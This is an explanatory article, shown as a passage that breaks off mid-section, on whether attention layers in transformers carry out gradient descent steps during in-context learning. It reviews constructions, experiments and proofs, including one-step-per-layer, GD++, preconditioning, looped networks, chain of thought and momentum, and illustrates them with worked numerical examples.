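# Do stacked attention layers carry out several steps of gradient descent in pretrained transformers?

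## What has to be explained, and two meanings of "gradient descent"

In-context learning is the improvement of a language model on a task through examples in its prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. The term owes its current sense to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, who presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They typically put between 10 and 100 examples of a task in the prompt and let the model continue the text. A small prompt of this kind, for sorting film reviews, might be:

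> Review: The plot never gets going. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: I walked out after an hour. Sentiment:

The first two reviews with their labels are the demonstrations, and the third is the query. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the experimenter takes the more probable of "Positive" and "Negative" as its answer. Demonstrations can improve accuracy a great deal. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested a model with 1.3 billion weights on SST2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The model labelled 70.5% of them correctly with no demonstrations and 92.7% with up to 32.

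It is less clear how much of this is learning. A model trained on a large part of the web has already been trained on film reviews, and the demonstrations may mostly indicate which task is wanted and which two words to use as answers. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open by using a term that covers both learning a new task and recognising an old one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on In-context Learning* that the effect is also fragile, since accuracy depends on the wording of the template and on the choice and order of the demonstrations.

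Machine learning normally means changing weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The prompt changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between prompt and prediction. So perhaps the activations run a learning algorithm, and gradient descent is the obvious candidate because it was used to train the network. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled even for simple regression problems, where the case for a known algorithm is strongest.

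### The transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. From then on the network keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling:

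$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is attention and MLP is the feed-forward part. The stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel, because what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

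Only attention moves information between positions. At each position, three weight matrices turn the stream vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The network takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In the film prompt, the answer has to appear after the last "Sentiment:". If the query there matches the keys at the two earlier labels, the output will contain information about those labels. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward part then applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately.

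Much of the theory drops the softmax. In linear attention the output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q)$, which equals $\left(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\right) q$. The matrix in brackets is built entirely from the prompt, and it multiplies the query just as a weight matrix would. Both claims about gradient descent described below start from this regrouping.

A transformer computes its layers in order, so within one forward pass, layer 10 receives nothing from layer 11. After the last layer (the 96th in GPT-3), an output matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

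### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Gradient descent is a procedure for lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change. Each step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Suppose a model with a single parameter, $\hat y = wx$, is fitted to two data points, $x=1, y=2$ and $x=2, y=4$, so the right answer is $w=2$. The loss is half the mean squared error, $w$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1. The gradient at the start is −5, so the first step takes $w$ to 0.5. The second takes it to 0.875. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining error, and after twelve steps $w$ is about 1.94. It matters whether a stack of layers can take several steps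 because a single step can leave the model far from the right answer, as it does here.

Fine-tuning is gradient descent on the weights of a pretrained model, using a smaller set of examples for one task. To fine-tune on the film reviews, an engineer would adjust the weights to make the correct labels for the labelled reviews more probable, then give the model the third review alone.

In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the gradient. The forward pass runs first, from the bottom layer to the top, and the loss measures how far the final output is from the correct label. Backpropagation then starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the top layer's output, often called the error signal. Multiplying this by the derivative of the top layer's output with respect to its input gives the error signal for the layer below, and repeating this step gives the error signal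 for every layer down to layer 1. Each layer's error signal and the input it received in the forward pass together give the gradient for its weights. In a 24-layer model, the update to layer 5 therefore depends on layers 6 to 24.

### Two claims under one name

"In-context learning is gradient descent" can mean two quite different things, and they differ in what the descent is supposed to act on.

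According to the first claim, the forward pass fits a small model to the demonstrations. The parameters of this implicit model exist only in the activations. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, propose that transformers encode such models in their hidden activations and update them as new examples appear in the prompt. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, work with a linear model $y = Wx$ and $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$. Let $r_i = y_i - W x_i$ be the gap between the label of demonstration $i$ and the model's prediction for it. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error then adds this matrix to $W$:

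$$\frac{\eta}{N}\left(r_1 x_1^\top + r_2 x_2^\top + \dots + r_N x_N^\top\right)$$

Each term is a prediction error multiplied by an input. Computing it requires no backpropagation through the transformer, because the inputs and labels are in the prompt and the residual stream can hold the current predictions. The sum also has the same form as the bracketed matrix in linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues give weights with which a single linear attention layer performs exactly this step.

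Dai and colleagues make the second claim, that gradient descent acts on the transformer itself. In their account, a prompt changes the model's behaviour as fine-tuning on the demonstrations would, an effect they call implicit fine-tuning. They rewrite linear attention to the demonstration tokens as an update to the matrix that the head would apply without demonstrations, and then compare prompted and fine-tuned models on classification tasks.

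The film prompt shows how the two claims differ. If the first holds, some layers turn each review into a vector of features, and some layers fit a simple rule from those features to the two labels. If the second holds, the entire network responds to the third review roughly as it would after being fine-tuned on the other two. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) call the second claim the strong correspondence and describe the two uses of "gradient descent" as incompatible. The gradient of a linear model is a short formula, whereas the gradient of a transformer depends on every layer, including those above the layer being updated, which a forward pass cannot access when it reaches that layer (Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality). Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other, and an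 objection that refutes the second may not affect the first.

The word "implicit" can also mislead, because an implicit weight update may never be computed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing part of a prompt and making a particular small change to the feed-forward weights gives the same output as leaving the prompt whole. They state that the hardware never computes this weight change. They also present the changes, token by token, as a form of gradient descent, and note that any sequence of additive updates can take that form. For an update $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, one can define the loss $L_i(W) = -\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$, and a gradient step on it with learning rate $h$ adds exactly $G_i$. So we learn very little from the statement that a transformer "performs gradient descent" unless someone specifies the loss and shows that it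 is related to the task.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence consists of constructions, which are proofs that weights exist with which a transformer would carry out the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers can perform one gradient step on one example, and that stacking such groups of layers gives more steps. They describe these results as bounds on what it takes to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. More recently, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct attention weights that imitate a method from reinforcement learning. They state that the match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and they separately measure the strength of the match in language models.

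Other evidence comes from small transformers trained only on regression prompts, with no text. Von Oswald and colleagues draw a new random linear function for every prompt, give the network ten noiseless input-output pairs (in most experiments), and train it to predict the output for one more input. Every prompt has the same layout. Training found whatever algorithm the network contains, so this is stronger evidence than an existence proof. Identifying the algorithm is harder. The main model of Akyürek and colleagues, with 16 layers, agrees closely with ordinary least squares, the exact solution that minimises squared error. But gradient descent also approaches a least-squares solution if it runs long enough, so agreement on the final answer does not distinguish the two.

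*The Illusion of Replacement* cites contrary evidence that transformers trained on least-squares prompts fail when the distribution of the prompts shifts. This is stronger evidence against exact least squares than against gradient descent, because gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also breaks down under such shifts. In the worked example above, tripling both inputs would make the error in $w$ grow by a quarter at each step instead of shrinking.

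The title question instead concerns models pretrained on ordinary text, which pick up in-context learning although nobody trains them on rows of input-label pairs. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights that pretraining produces and for any well-defined task. Proofs of the first do not establish the second, and Shen and colleagues doubt that such proofs even lend it much support.

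One of their arguments is that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues has far more zeros than real weights do. At the width of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. This argument seems weak. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction. Elhage and colleagues add that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating a sparse matrix usually fills it with non-zero entries, so counting zeros cannot rule the mechanism out. The broader complaint still holds, because a construction does not show what pretraining on text will produce. Von Oswald and colleagues also expect their findings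 on simplified transformers to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### What depth might do

All of this leaves several possible roles for a stack of layers.

- On the step-per-layer view, each layer performs one gradient step on an implicit model, so a deeper network simply takes more steps.
- The layers might instead use momentum, in which each update carries along a decaying share of the earlier ones, and so need fewer steps.
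- They might carry out a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and can get close to the solution in very few steps.
- On the implicit fine-tuning view, the prompt acts as a weight update at every layer of the transformer, and depth is just the depth of the network that this update alters.
- Or the layers might do different jobs, as with the induction heads of Elhage and colleagues, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and which appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

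## One gradient step per layer

The step-per-layer view rests on a construction by von Oswald and colleagues, in which one linear attention layer exactly reproduces one gradient step on the demonstrations. A second copy of the layer then takes a second step. The algebra also shows what has to change between layers for the steps to add up.

### The construction

Each demonstration occupies one token, a vector $(x_i, y_i)$ with the input in the upper slots and the label in the lower one. The query token is $(x_q, 0)$, and the prediction will build up in its empty label slot. The implicit model $y = Wx$ starts at $W = 0$. The layer needs key, query and value matrices and a projection matrix $P$, which multiplies the head's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream:

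$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix does the reverse and flips the sign, so demonstration $i$ contributes $-y_i$ to the label slot and nothing to the input slots. The projection supplies the learning rate. Summed over the demonstrations, the layer's effect on the label slot of token $j$ is

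$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the step that gradient descent takes from $W = 0$, where the error on each demonstration is its label. For another starting point $W_0$, the lower left block of the value matrix must contain $W_0$, which turns each value into $W_0 x_i - y_i$. The query token's label slot goes from 0 to $-\Delta W x_q$, and changing the sign at the end gives the prediction. The activations contain only the products of $\Delta W$ with the inputs, not $\Delta W$ itself.

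Unlike standard attention, the construction has no softmax, and its query token supplies no key or value. It also makes the substantial assumption that each input already shares a token with its label.

### Why a second layer takes a second step

After the first layer, the label slot of demonstration $i$ holds $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. This is the residual, the part of the label that the updated model does not yet predict. An identical second layer treats the residuals as labels and takes a gradient step from zero on them:

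$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\,x_i^\top$$

But this is exactly the step that gradient descent would take from $\Delta W$ on the original labels. So the second layer continues where the first one stopped, and the query's label slot holds the sum of the two steps. The same argument applies to every later layer.

Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, so the correct answer is 6. To keep the numbers round, let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors (the earlier example used half the mean), with a learning rate of 0.1. The products of each input and its label sum to 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, so the first layer raises the weight by a tenth of that, from 0 to 1. It also subtracts 1 from the first label and 2 from the second, leaving 1 and 2. The sum in the second layer is then 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, so that layer adds 0.5 to the weight, and the third layer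 adds 0.25.

| Layers so far | Labels of the demonstrations | Weight | Prediction | Weight if the labels never change | Prediction if the labels never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 3 | 9 |

The last two columns describe a stack of layers that updates only the query token. Every layer adds the same 1 to the weight, so the prediction happens to be 6 after two layers but is 9 after three. Gradient descent therefore requires each layer to compute its update from inputs that already reflect earlier layers' steps, rather than repeat the same update. The construction meets this requirement because attention updates the demonstrations along with the query.

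In the construction, every demonstration attends to all the others, but in GPT-style language models a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. With that restriction applied to the example (still leaving out the query's own key and value), the first layer lowers the label of (1, 2) only to 1.8, because the demonstration (2, 4) comes later in the prompt. The predictions become 3, 4.74, 5.73 and 6.28, and they overshoot the right answer before returning to it. This process resembles gradient descent but is not gradient descent on the two demonstrations.

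The number of layers this method would need depends on the curvature of the loss. In the example, each layer halves the remaining error. With inputs of several dimensions, the curvature $\lambda$ varies by direction, and one step multiplies the error in a given direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The learning rate $\eta$ has to stay below $2/\lambda$ for the largest $\lambda$, or the error in that direction grows. This limit makes progress slow in directions where the curvature is small. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the condition number. If it is 100 and the learning rate is one over the largest curvature, a stack of 96 layers still leaves about 38% of the error in the flattest direction. A network that takes one plain step per layer would therefore be a poor solver for all but well-conditioned problems, and training could reduce the loss further by finding a better method.

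### What trained networks do

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a single linear attention layer on regression with ten-dimensional inputs and compared it with the constructed layer, whose learning rate they had tuned. On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers gave nearly the same predictions. They also responded nearly the same way to small changes in the query. For a linear model, this response is the implicit weight vector. The weights of the two layers matched closely enough that, after correcting for one arbitrary scale factor, the researchers could average them without raising the loss.

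Perhaps the best evidence that this single layer performs a gradient step is that it fails where gradient descent fails. On inputs larger than any in training, the loss of the trained layer and the loss of one gradient step rose together. When applied repeatedly, the trained layer diverged, and so did gradient descent at the same learning rate, because a rate tuned for a single step is too large for many. Scaling both updates by 0.75 made both improve steadily for 50 steps. We would not expect a network that merely approximated the right answers in the training range to fail in the same ways.

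Deeper networks do not behave like plain gradient descent. Trained linear networks with $K$ layers generally reach a lower loss than $K$ plain steps with a well-tuned learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a modified algorithm, which they call GD++, describes them much better. In GD++, every layer takes its gradient step on the labels and also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

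The columns of $X$ are the inputs of the demonstrations, and $\gamma$ is a small number. A single attention head can do both if its value matrix also passes on the inputs and its projection multiplies them by $-\gamma$. The query's input goes through the same transformation, so the prediction is still a linear function of the original query.

The transformation helps because it evens out the curvature. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ has curvature $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$ afterwards, which hardly changes the small values and shrinks the large ones. In tasks with 25 demonstrations, the curvatures ran from 0.097 to 7.7 over 10,000 tasks, and the trained network had $\gamma \approx 0.099$. With these numbers the smallest curvature stays near 0.095 and nothing exceeds about 1.5, so the ratio between the extremes falls from about 80 to about 16. The next layer can then take a larger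 step. (GD++ is in fact a second-order method, but the proof belongs with the other evidence for such methods.)

GD++ closely fits several architectures. One learning rate and one value of $\gamma$ were enough to match the performance of a two-layer looped network, which applies the same weights twice, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones again did not hurt performance. To match a five-layer network with separate weights in every layer, GD++ needed a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten values in total. With these values, GD++ and the network agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and implicit weights. A twelve-layer network with four heads per layer and feed-forward blocks also stayed close to twelve steps of GD++.

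However, the evidence gets weaker with depth. Averaging the weights of the five-layer network with the construction raised the loss, which von Oswald and colleagues attributed to scaling factors that can be shifted between layers. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs also declined for deep networks with separate weights in each layer. The claim about deeper networks therefore rests mainly on what they compute, and much less on direct inspection of how they compute it. Fitting ten numbers also makes it easier for GD++ to match a network than fitting one learning rate would, although ten is still very few compared with the number of weights.

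The 16-layer transformers of Akyürek and colleagues closely matched exact least squares, but this does not count against one step per layer. The only gradient methods in the comparison were a single step on all the demonstrations and a single pass that used one demonstration at a time. A transformer that took one step in each of its 16 layers would also have differed from both.

### Layers that prepare the data

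In most prompts, the input and its label are different tokens, sometimes far apart, and a layer must combine them before the construction can start. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with two-layer networks and prompts that alternated between inputs and labels. The trained networks matched one gradient step rather than two. During training, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the next token, shortly before the loss fell to the level of one gradient step. This suggests that the first layer copies the label into its input's token and the second layer takes the step.

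This copying needed a softmax in the first layer, and the researchers could not train the network without it. Softmax is less helpful for the gradient step itself. A trained layer with a single softmax head could not match one step, because softmax turns even a score of zero into a positive weight, which adds an unwanted offset. Two heads came much closer because one can subtract the other's offset, and the trained weights showed this cancellation. Layer normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream that standard transformers apply before attention, also lowered accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

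The number of layers is at most an upper limit on the number of gradient steps. In Akyürek and colleagues' construction for standard transformers, one step takes several layers, because moving a number between tokens, multiplying, dividing and adding each take a layer. Some layers may also have to compute features, since a linear rule on raw word vectors will not sort film reviews very well. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a feed-forward network before the attention layer lets that layer fit a linear model to nonlinear features of the inputs, and they confirm this on sine waves, with one step after the feature computation. A language model that worked this way would use its lower layers for computing features and copying, and only the layers above them could take gradient steps.

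### The best weights for a stack of layers

The experiments show what training found in particular networks. A separate line of work asks which weights minimise the training loss, and whether training must reach them. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, study linear attention on random regression tasks. They set most blocks of each layer's matrices to zero and leave one free block $A_\ell$ in the matrix that combines keys and queries. Whatever values the free blocks take, layer $\ell$ then computes

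$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell \nabla R(w_\ell)$$

where $R$ is half the mean squared error on the demonstrations. If $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is plain gradient descent. Otherwise it is preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix corrects for directions where the loss is much steeper than in others.

For one layer they can say exactly which weights are best, and without setting any blocks to zero beforehand. The best layer takes one preconditioned step. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, its step size is

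$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

with $n$ the number of demonstrations. For long prompts this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, which cancels the difference between steep and flat directions. For short prompts the second term matters more and makes the step cautious. With ten demonstrations in ten dimensions and a variance of one in each, the best step size is 10/21, a little under a half.

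This preconditioner is stored in the weights, so it reflects the average training prompt and cannot adapt to the current one. GD++ transforms the inputs using $XX^\top$, which the layer computes from the current demonstrations, so the transformation changes with each prompt.

The results become weaker as layers are added. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues prove that some optimal solution takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate, but the proof assumes the zero blocks, symmetric free blocks, and inputs with equal variance in every direction. For more than two layers, they show only that there are critical points of this kind, where the gradient of the training loss is zero and training could stop, or at least points where the gradient is arbitrarily small. In these solutions, every $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the inverse covariance of the inputs (the matrix that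 undoes their unequal variances). The loss also has other critical points, and the theory does not determine which one training will reach.

Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs with variances from 0.0625 to 1. Based on the average curvature, three plain gradient steps with a learning rate of one would leave about 82% of the error in the direction with the lowest variance. The trained networks brought the loss close to zero, and their blocks converged to multiples of the inverse covariance in every layer. When Ahn and colleagues also trained the blocks that transform the inputs, the networks learned a preconditioned form of GD++, with small steps in the lower layers and larger ones at the top. Larger steps make sense at the top because the lower layers have already evened out the inputs.

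These experiments support the step-per-layer view less than they seem to. With most blocks held at zero, the network can only run some version of preconditioned gradient descent, so training determined the preconditioner and the step sizes but not the kind of algorithm. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues could have learned a different kind, so they are better evidence on this point.

### Layers with shared weights

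Ahn and colleagues do not prove that training a deep stack will end at the repeated steps. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, prove a result of this kind for a looped network, where one linear attention layer runs $L$ times. Sharing the weights simplifies the problem a great deal, because it leaves only a single matrix $A$ to find. The loss measures how far $(I - A\Sigma)^L$ is from zero, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. This is the matrix form of the shrinking factor from the example.

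They prove that the best $A$ is close to the inverse covariance of the input distribution, and that the looped network then takes exactly $L$ preconditioned steps. They also prove that training converges when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. It relies mainly on showing that the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large, so training cannot get stuck far from the solution.

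The assumptions are demanding. The theorem on the best weights requires

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \frac{1}{2^{2L}}$$

for inputs of dimension $d$. With five dimensions and two loops, this asks for about 41 million demonstrations in each prompt. In experiments the same solution emerged with very few demonstrations, even fewer than the number of dimensions, so the condition probably reflects the method of proof. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, raise a more serious objection. The final loss that Gatmiry and colleagues can guarantee is no better than what a single gradient step achieves, so their theorem does not show that looping helps. Huang and colleagues then tighten the estimates. In their version the number of demonstrations need only exceed the dimension by logarithmic factors, and a looped network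 provably beats a single layer.

Gatmiry and colleagues' most informative experiment changes the number of loops after training. They trained networks with two or five loops and then ran them for more, and the loss kept falling, even on inputs with a different covariance from the training data. A network that had learned to produce the answer after exactly two passes would not be expected to improve on the third. The test works only for looped networks, because a network with separate weights has no further layer to run.

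The same shrinking factor determines how far new prompts can differ from the training data before such a network fails. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new prompts whose variance in every direction is above zero and below twice its training value. Above twice that value, the factor for the steepest direction exceeds one in absolute value, and extra loops make the prediction worse.

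### Steps written out as text

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate results before its answer, is another way to run one layer many times. Huang and colleagues study a one-layer linear transformer that must output the weight vector of a regression task instead of the label of a query. They prove that, without intermediate results, the best such transformer takes one gradient step with learning rate $n/(n+d+1)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $d$ is the dimension. For 20 demonstrations in ten dimensions, this leaves 35% of the initial squared error on average. With chain of thought, the transformer adds its current estimate of the weights to the end of the prompt as a new token, then computes the next estimate from the longer prompt, and repeats. The number of steps needed to recover the weights almost exactly grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

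The mechanism differs from stacking in that the demonstrations stay the same and only the last token changes. That token holds the current weights $w$ and a constant 1, and the key-query matrix combines the two so that the attention score on demonstration $i$ is the current prediction error, $w^\top x_i - y_i$. The value is the input $x_i$ multiplied by the negative learning rate, so the weighted sum is a gradient step. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the scores are −2 and −4 at first and −1 and −2 after one step, and the weight after the first three steps is again 1, 1.5 and 1.75. So the labels can stay fixed if something else in the context records the progress so far and the next step uses it.

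Huang and colleagues prove that training finds this solution, but the training signal already contains most of it, because the target at each step is the weight vector that true gradient descent would have reached. The proof also assumes that training starts from matrices in which the irrelevant blocks are zero and the remaining blocks share their eigenvectors. In experiments, the network reached the same pattern from random starting weights, and ten written steps brought the error near zero. However, it was still trained on the intermediate answers, which pretraining on text does not provide.

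*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) removes this help by basing the training signal only on the final prediction, in nearly the same set-up. Training with more iterations moves the one-layer transformer towards a general gradient descent solver, and its performance on unfamiliar data improves even when the training loss was already zero. The model can therefore learn an iterative method without being shown the individual steps. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports that a one-layer linear transformer with chain of thought learns the heavy-ball method, a form of momentum, instead of plain gradient descent.

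### Softmax and classification

Nearly all of this work concerns regression with linear attention, while sorting film reviews is classification and language models use softmax attention. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) still studies regression, but shows that $K$ softmax layers approximate $K$ gradient steps when the prompt is very long. Its numerical check uses eight layers with constructed weights, which match gradient descent almost exactly when given a few hundred demonstrations. But the step size is 0.01. For inputs with a variance of one, eight plain gradient steps of that size remove only about 8% of the error, so the check covers only a small part of the descent.

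For classification, softmax turns out to be an advantage. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of +1 and −1 and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$. The margin of a demonstration is $m_i = y_i\,\theta^\top x_i$, which is positive when the classifier gets it right and large when it does so clearly. They use the exponential loss, the average of $e^{-m_i}$, a close relative of the usual loss in logistic regression. Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives

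$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = -\sum_{i} \frac{e^{-m_i}}{\sum_j e^{-m_j}}\; y_i x_i$$

The fractions are the softmax of the negative margins, so a softmax head that scores each demonstration by its negative margin takes an exact step of normalised gradient descent, even on a short prompt. If one demonstration has a margin of 2 and another a margin of 0, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the step depends mostly on the demonstration that the classifier has not yet classified correctly. With more layers, $\theta$ approaches the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

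As in Huang and colleagues, the last token carries the current weights from layer to layer, and the demonstrations stay unchanged. Each input token already holds the product $y_i x_i$, so the layers don't have to compute it.

The training result covers less than the construction. Zhang and Cao train a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, then apply that layer repeatedly themselves. They prove that the trained layer performs the normalised version although its teacher performed the ordinary one, and they take this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms of their own. A simpler explanation is that the layer could not copy its teacher exactly. Zhang and Cao also prove that training keeps the layer's matrices in a form with only two adjustable numbers, and a softmax layer of that form can only take normalised steps.

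### Without weight sharing

All the convergence proofs for several steps depend on running one layer repeatedly, either in a loop or through written tokens. A looped network can only repeat the same operation, so if it solves the regression at all, it has to do so by iteration. Looped language models exist and would make a good test case, but ordinary pretrained ones have different weights in every layer, so no two layers have to do the same thing. Gatmiry and colleagues list convergence without weight sharing as an open problem. They found that one layer looped $L$ times reaches roughly the same loss as $L$ separate layers, but the two networks could be using different algorithms.

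Some results suggest that separate layers might end up alike anyway. At the critical points that Ahn and colleagues describe, the matrices of different layers differ only by a scalar factor. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) has a stronger result for a special case, noiseless regression where each layer's matrix remains a multiple of the identity throughout training. The loss then depends on the layers symmetrically, so layers that start from the same value, such as zero, receive the same updates and stay equal. Training them is then equivalent to training one layer applied in a loop. Language models, however, start from random weights that differ between layers, so they lack the equal start that this result requires.

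Von Oswald and colleagues found that, in small networks trained on noiseless linear regression, five layers with separate weights performed better than one layer looped ten times. They attribute the difference to the separate learning rate and $\gamma$ at each layer. Training therefore settled on a sequence of different steps, even though repeating one good step would also have worked.

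## Depth as momentum

In plain gradient descent, each step depends only on the current error. Momentum adds a velocity $v$, which carries a decaying share of earlier steps into the next one. The heavy-ball method updates both quantities:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + v_{t+1}$$

The momentum coefficient $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the method is plain gradient descent.

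This example again uses the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), with half the sum of squared errors as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, and sets $\beta$ to 0.2. The velocity starts at zero, so the first step is the same as before. The second step adds 0.5 from the gradient and 0.2 from the first step.

| Step | Weight without momentum | Added by the gradient | Carried over | Weight with momentum |
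|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.005 | 0.058 | 2.053 |

The fourth step overshoots because velocity from earlier steps continues to move it when the gradient is almost zero. According to the online article *Why Momentum Really Works*, momentum allows a larger range of step sizes but also creates its own oscillations.

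One dimension shows only the mechanics. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 would reach the right answer here in a single step, so there is no need for momentum. It helps when the condition number is large, which is where plain gradient descent is slow. Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, derive the rates for a simplified stack of layers. With condition number $\kappa$ and the best fixed settings, the worst error shrinks at each step by these factors (for momentum, only in the long run):

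$$\text{plain: } \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1} \qquad\qquad \text{with momentum: } \frac{\sqrt{\kappa} - 1}{\sqrt{\kappa} + 1}$$

For a condition number of 100, the factors are 0.98 and 0.82. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 230 plain steps, but about 45 with momentum, allowing for the oscillations at the start. When the condition number is close to 1, both methods converge almost at once and momentum has no advantage, so *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* keeps the number of demonstrations proportional to the dimension. With far more demonstrations, the curvatures would be nearly equal and the experiment could not distinguish the two methods.

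These rates also assume the same step size at every step, which holds for a looped network but not for a stack with separate weights. Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another. The best fixed learning rate is 0.4, and two steps leave 36% of the error in both directions. A first step with learning rate 1 and a second with 0.25 leave no error. Well-chosen step sizes can therefore match the error that momentum reaches by the last layer, so a low error after few layers is not evidence that the network keeps a velocity. Von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer networks learned a separate learning rate for each layer.

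### Why the residual stream is not a velocity

The residual stream is a running sum of everything the layers have added, but a running sum alone is not momentum. *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers* (Dutta and Sra, 2024) writes both plain gradient descent and momentum as weighted sums of past gradients. In plain gradient descent, every gradient's weight is the learning rate, but momentum gives older gradients more weight because they also contribute to later steps through the velocity. In the example, the three gradient contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.15. After three steps, momentum multiplies them by 1.24, 1.2 and 1, for a total of 1.99.

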